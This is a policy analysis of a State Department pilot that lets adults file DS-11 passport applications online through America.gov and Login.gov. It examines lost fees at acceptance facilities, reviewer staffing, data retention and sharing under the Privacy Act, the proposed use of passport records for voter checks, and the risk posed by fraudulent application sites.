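Acceptance facilities currently keep the $35 execution fee, which would total about $443 million a year if applicants paid it on all 12.67 million DS-11 applications estimated in the Federal Register. That averages about 1,700 applications and $59,000 for each of the 7,500 facilities, though a large city post office will handle far more than a village library.

The facilities would lose only part of that money. The total includes fees for children, whom the pilot excludes, and for a small number of people who apply directly at the Department's own agencies. Many adults would still apply in person, by choice or because they failed an online check. If half of all DS-11 applications moved online, as has happened with renewals, the facilities would lose about $222 million a year.

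Their net loss would be smaller, because they would also have less work. Suppose a county clerk's office handles 5,000 applications a year, and each takes 20 minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour. The office collects $175,000 and spends $50,000 on that time, so losing every application would cost it $125,000, provided it could give the employee something else to do. A small library that pays one part-time clerk from passport fees might not have other work for that clerk. Post offices also sell passport photos for about $15, but they would probably keep some of those sales, since a third of online renewers still pay for a photo.

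The best evidence of how facilities might react comes from a separate dispute over the Department's order that nonprofit libraries stop taking passport applications. The Otis Library in Norwich, Connecticut, had offered the service for 18 years, and its director told AP (2026) that people still called every day to ask for it. Frommer's reported that libraries would lose income and that some were the only place in town to apply. In July 2026 the House passed a bill that would let nonprofit libraries take applications again. These were reactions to a ban that ended the service at once, whereas the pilot would draw applicants away gradually.

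A gradual loss of applications could still close some counters. The average facility handles about seven applications per working day. If half of those moved online, the facility would still need trained staff and regular hours for the remaining three or four. If it closed, families with children and people who can't pass the online checks would have to travel further. The Department could offset the loss by raising the fee for in-person applications, as it proposed in its *Schedule of Fees for Consular Services* (2016), which led to an increase from $25 to $35. But people who have no choice about how they apply would then pay more.

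### The work that would move to the Department

The Department hasn't published how long its staff take to review the recorded oath and identity evidence for each online DS-11. The table shows how many full-time reviewers the Department would need at 5 or 15 minutes per application, if each reviewer worked 1,800 hours a year.

| Share of DS-11s online | Applications a year | Fees facilities would lose | Reviewers at 5 minutes | Reviewers at 15 minutes |
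|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.27 million | $44 million | 59 | 176 |
| 25% | 3.17 million | $111 million | 147 | 440 |
| 50% | 6.33 million | $222 million | 293 | 880 |
| 100% | 12.67 million | $443 million | 587 | 1,760 |

The Department had 1,540 passport specialists in July 2024. If each online application added five minutes of work, moving half of DS-11s online would add enough work to occupy about a fifth of them. At 15 minutes, it would occupy more than half. Online applications would also save some work, because there would be no envelopes to open, forms to scan or paper to store. But contractors do much of that work, so the savings wouldn't free many specialists.

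The Department might be able to have contractors watch the recordings and refer anything suspicious to a specialist. GAO reports that only State employees may adjudicate passports, but the Department's regulations allow it to authorise contractors to administer oaths. In 2023, it put contractors at some of its agency counters so that specialists could concentrate on adjudication. Using contractors to review the recordings would, however, again separate the person who checks the applicant from the person who decides the application.

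The Department charges online applicants the same $35 execution fee, so it should in principle be able to pay for the staff. But the Bureau of Consular Affairs depends entirely on fees, and GAO notes that separate laws govern how it can spend each one. Sanchez doesn't report whether the Department can keep the execution fee and spend it on reviewers.

A newly hired specialist needs about 16 months to become fully productive, according to a 2019 Department memo that GAO cites, and experienced staff have to train new hires and check their work in the meantime. The Department would have had to hire new specialists by July 2026 for them to be fully productive when the pilot ends in November 2027.

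## What happens to applicants' personal data?

Danilo Reyes, the hypothetical new citizen from Toledo, gives personal data to at least two agencies when he applies online. GSA runs America.gov and Login.gov, while the State Department decides on the application and keeps the passport records. America.gov has a stated policy of not saving chats, but press accounts of the pilot don't cover how long either agency keeps his selfie, licence images or oath video. In October 2026 the State Department proposed sharing passport records with other bodies so they can check whether people are eligible to vote.

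### Where each piece of data goes

The table follows the steps that Sanchez describes. The recipients are partly inferred from which agency runs each system.

| Data | Where Reyes enters it | Who probably receives it | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | America.gov | GSA, and possibly the company whose model answers | America.gov says it saves no conversations |
| Files uploaded to the chat | America.gov | GSA, and possibly the company whose model answers | Unclear whether the same promise covers files |
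| Licence images and selfie | Login.gov | GSA and its contractors, perhaps the State Department | Unclear |
| Social Security number and address | Login.gov | GSA, the bodies whose records it checks, and the State Department | Unclear for Login.gov; the Department's copy probably joins the passport record |
| USCIS number, emergency contact and occupation | America.gov | The State Department, and USCIS if the Department checks the number | Probably as part of the passport record |
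| Passport photo | America.gov | The State Department | Probably as part of the passport record |
| Oath recording | Apparently America.gov | The State Department | Unclear |

Past State Department privacy assessments have listed a retention period of 100 years for many passport records. If the Department treats the oath recording as part of the application, it could well keep the video until after Reyes's death.

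It is also unclear whether GSA keeps a copy of the form. FedScoop reported that the State Department hosts the back end, so the department presumably stores the finished application. But Reyes types his answers into America.gov, whose infrastructure GSA hosts, so his data may pass through GSA's servers first.

Paper applications expose personal data too. A clerk sees the applicant's Social Security number, the post carries the original citizenship document, and staff at the lockbox open the envelope. The pilot takes those people out of the process but adds Login.gov, its contractors and some new kinds of data. A thief who broke into a store of selfies, licence images and oath videos could copy thousands at once. Reyes couldn't change his face as he could a stolen password, and the thief could use a video of his face and voice to make a deepfake.

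### Chats, tracking and Google's access

Bureaucracy Times reports that America.gov promises on its privacy page not to use web tracking or save conversations. Since the chatbot also requires no account, this helps people who want to ask about a parent's immigration history without giving a name.

The promise leaves open what data the companies behind the chatbot can see or keep. Users can ask follow-up questions, so some system has to store the conversation while it lasts. Presumably the site then deletes it, but the company that supplies the model might keep its own log, for instance to detect abuse. The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026) describes Google as a technology partner without saying what data Google can see. It is also unclear what data xAI can see, since its Grok model answers users too.

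GSA runs a separate AI platform called USAi, whose privacy policy says that model vendors have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents. That policy doesn't apply to America.gov, but GSA could plausibly have set up the site in the same way. Google would then supply the model but never see Reyes's questions.

It is also uncertain whether chats may be used to train AI models. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that stop AI vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. This makes Google less likely to train Gemini on people's chats. But an agency can consent, and it isn't obvious that a question from a member of the public counts as government data. Selfies and oath videos raise the same issue, because they would be useful for training face-matching and deepfake-detection software.

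Until GSA answers these questions, people have good reason to give the chatbot as little personal information as possible. Someone who uploads a letter to ask what it means can black out their Social Security number first.

Signing in changes what the government can learn about a user. Kimery (2026), in *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions*, points to analytics tracking and a persistent browser identifier in Login.gov. The identifier is a value stored in the browser that lets a site recognise that browser on later visits. It can have a legitimate security purpose, such as detecting sign-ins from unfamiliar devices, but it could also link visits that the user thinks of as separate.

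America.gov's pledge could still be accurate, since Login.gov is a different service. Most users probably won't notice the difference, because they will move from one to the other partway through an application.

### What the Privacy Act requires

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main federal law on how agencies handle personal records. It applies to any "system of records", which GSA defines as a system whose information the agency retrieves by a person's name or another unique identifier. Anonymous chat logs may fall outside the Act even if some users typed their names, as long as staff don't in practice look anyone up by name. A chat history filed under Reyes's Login.gov account would probably be covered.

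An agency with such a system has to publish a system-of-records notice. Barnes and Bernstein (2026), in *How to Review a Privacy Act System of Records Notice*, explain that the notice tells the public:

- what records the agency collects, about whom and why
- who outside the agency will see them, and for what reason
- which Privacy Act rights the agency is limiting
- how people can see their own records and ask for changes

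The Act generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without written consent, with a long list of exceptions. Staff can see records they need for their jobs, and law enforcement agencies can ask for specific records in writing. The broadest exception is for "routine uses", which are disclosures the agency has listed in its notice. Each has to be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the data, but it doesn't have to be frequent. Before adding a routine use, an agency has to allow at least 30 days for public comment.

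Sending Reyes's registration number to USCIS to confirm his naturalisation would be easy to justify, because he gave the State Department the number so that it could check his citizenship. Sharing data becomes harder to justify when the new purpose has less to do with the passport.

Reyes can find out some of this himself. When an agency asks people for information that will go into a system of records, the Act requires the agency to tell them its legal authority for asking, the main purpose, the routine uses and what happens if they refuse. This statement should appear on or with the online form and is worth saving. He can also ask the Department for his records later, which might show whether it kept the video.

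### Passport records and voter checks

On 23 October 2026, about three weeks before the pilot was due to open, the State Department published a notice covering its passport records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected a month later. According to EPIC, the notice would let the Department share the records with government agencies and unnamed nonprofit organisations to determine "voter eligibility".

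EPIC argues that checking voters is wholly separate from issuing passports, so the sharing would violate the Privacy Act. It also says none of the laws the Department cites allows the Department to add this purpose after people have handed over their data. EPIC wants the Department to withdraw the notice.

The outcome of the dispute will probably depend on the word "compatible", which courts have read in different ways. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), an appeals court found that investigators had unlawfully sent a Marine reservist's file to his civilian employer. The court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the reason for collecting data and the reason for disclosing it. In *U.S. Postal Service v. National Association of Letter Carriers* (1993), another appeals court applied a looser test, roughly whether the disclosure would frustrate the original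 purpose.

The Department can argue that it collects passport data partly to establish citizenship, which is also what election officials want to know. That argument might satisfy the looser test, but it is weaker under *Britt* because people apply for passports to travel. Sharing the data with unnamed nonprofits is harder to defend under either test. In practice, a missing passport record is also no evidence that a voter is a noncitizen, because many citizens have no passport.

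EPIC's objection concerns passport records in general, so Reyes wouldn't avoid the sharing by applying at a post office. But the pilot could add to what the Department can share if the oath recordings and identity checks become part of the same system. The Department doesn't appear to have replied publicly to EPIC or said whether the change has taken effect.

### The case for one portal

The administration's main argument is convenience, which Rubio promised at the launch. A portal that already has someone's verified details can reuse them across services and show which services the person can use. Also at the launch, Mehmet Oz, who runs the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, presented a plan for people to verify their identity through Login.gov and pass the result to his agency, the Social Security Administration and Veterans Affairs.

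A shared sign-in can also be safer than many separate ones. If ten agencies each check identities for themselves, Reyes may have to send ten copies of his licence to systems of varying quality, while with Login.gov he could send just one. But someone who takes over his Login.gov account could reach more of his data.

The order that set up America.gov addresses fears of a central database by stating that the portal will not create "a centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people". But Bureaucracy Times points out that the same order routes sign-ins through Login.gov for services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies.

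Agencies could therefore keep their own records while Login.gov's logs show who signed in to which service and when. Those logs might reveal that someone applied for a passport, checked their veterans' benefits and looked into Medicare in the same week. According to Bureaucracy Times, the order doesn't address what these logs contain. The White House budget office has until about 28 December, 90 days after the signing, to issue instructions for carrying out the order, which could include limits on the logs.

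### The case against linking agencies' data

According to TechRadar's review of America.gov, handling everything from passports to Medicare "will require a lot more trust". This worry is fair because the services planned for the site need Social Security numbers and, in some cases, health information, while asking when a national park opens reveals very little.

Privacy groups had a broader complaint before America.gov existed. In March 2025 Trump signed an order on sharing data between agencies, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. The order required agency heads to review their rules on access to data, including their system-of-records notices, and to recommend within 30 days which to eliminate or change. As the title suggests, the administration argues that agencies miss waste and fraud when they can't see each other's records.

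In *Latest Executive Order Threatens to Shred Federal Privacy Protections* (2025), EPIC objected that the order would consolidate control over federal databases to an unprecedented degree and did not mention privacy. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) warned of central dossiers on nearly everyone in the country, and noted that Congress passed the Privacy Act after President Nixon used tax data and personnel records against political opponents. Lauren Harper (2026) of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which is suing for documents, wrote in March that the administration was on its way to a central database that AI could search.

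Barnes and Bernstein (2026), in *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974*, cite a 1973 government advisory report that helped shape the law. One of the report's principles was that people should be able to stop an agency from using their information for a new purpose without their consent. The Act only partly follows this principle, because an agency can add a routine use over people's objections. A critic quoted by The Record argued that people can choose not to use social media "but they can't avoid the government". Anyone who wants to travel abroad has to give the State Department their data in some form.

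These warnings are about the administration's wider data policy, and none is evidence that America.gov misuses data. The government has also promised not to create a central system of records, which is a fairly good answer to the fear that the portal itself will hold everything.

A promise about where data is stored is a much weaker answer to the worry about linking records. If agencies can search each other's files by Social Security number, an official can assemble a detailed picture of someone without a central database. Rules about who may search, for what purpose and how searches are recorded would protect people more. The State Department's October notice illustrates this, because it would open passport records to a new use without moving them into America.gov.

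### Websites that offer to apply for someone

For many applicants, the fraudulent sites the State Department warns about are a more immediate risk, and the pilot could make them more dangerous. A fake application page can plausibly ask for a licence photo, a selfie and a Social Security number because the real process asks for all three. A criminal could then use these to try to pass Login.gov's checks in the victim's name. The liveness check should stop many of these attempts, but the fake site could also ask the victim to record a video or read out the code that Login.gov sends to their phone, even though only Login.gov has a legitimate reason to ask for that code.

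A few checks will catch most fake sites. Applicants in the pilot should type America.gov into the browser instead of following an advertisement or a link in a message. They should also check that the address ends in ".gov", which only government bodies can register, and be suspicious of any total other than $165 for a standard adult passport book. Some private courier companies lawfully deliver paper applications for a fee, but they can't take the oath or sign for the customer.

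Someone who has given their details to a fake site should freeze their credit with the three main credit bureaus and report the theft to the Federal Trade Commission. If they used the same password for Login.gov, they should change it straight away.
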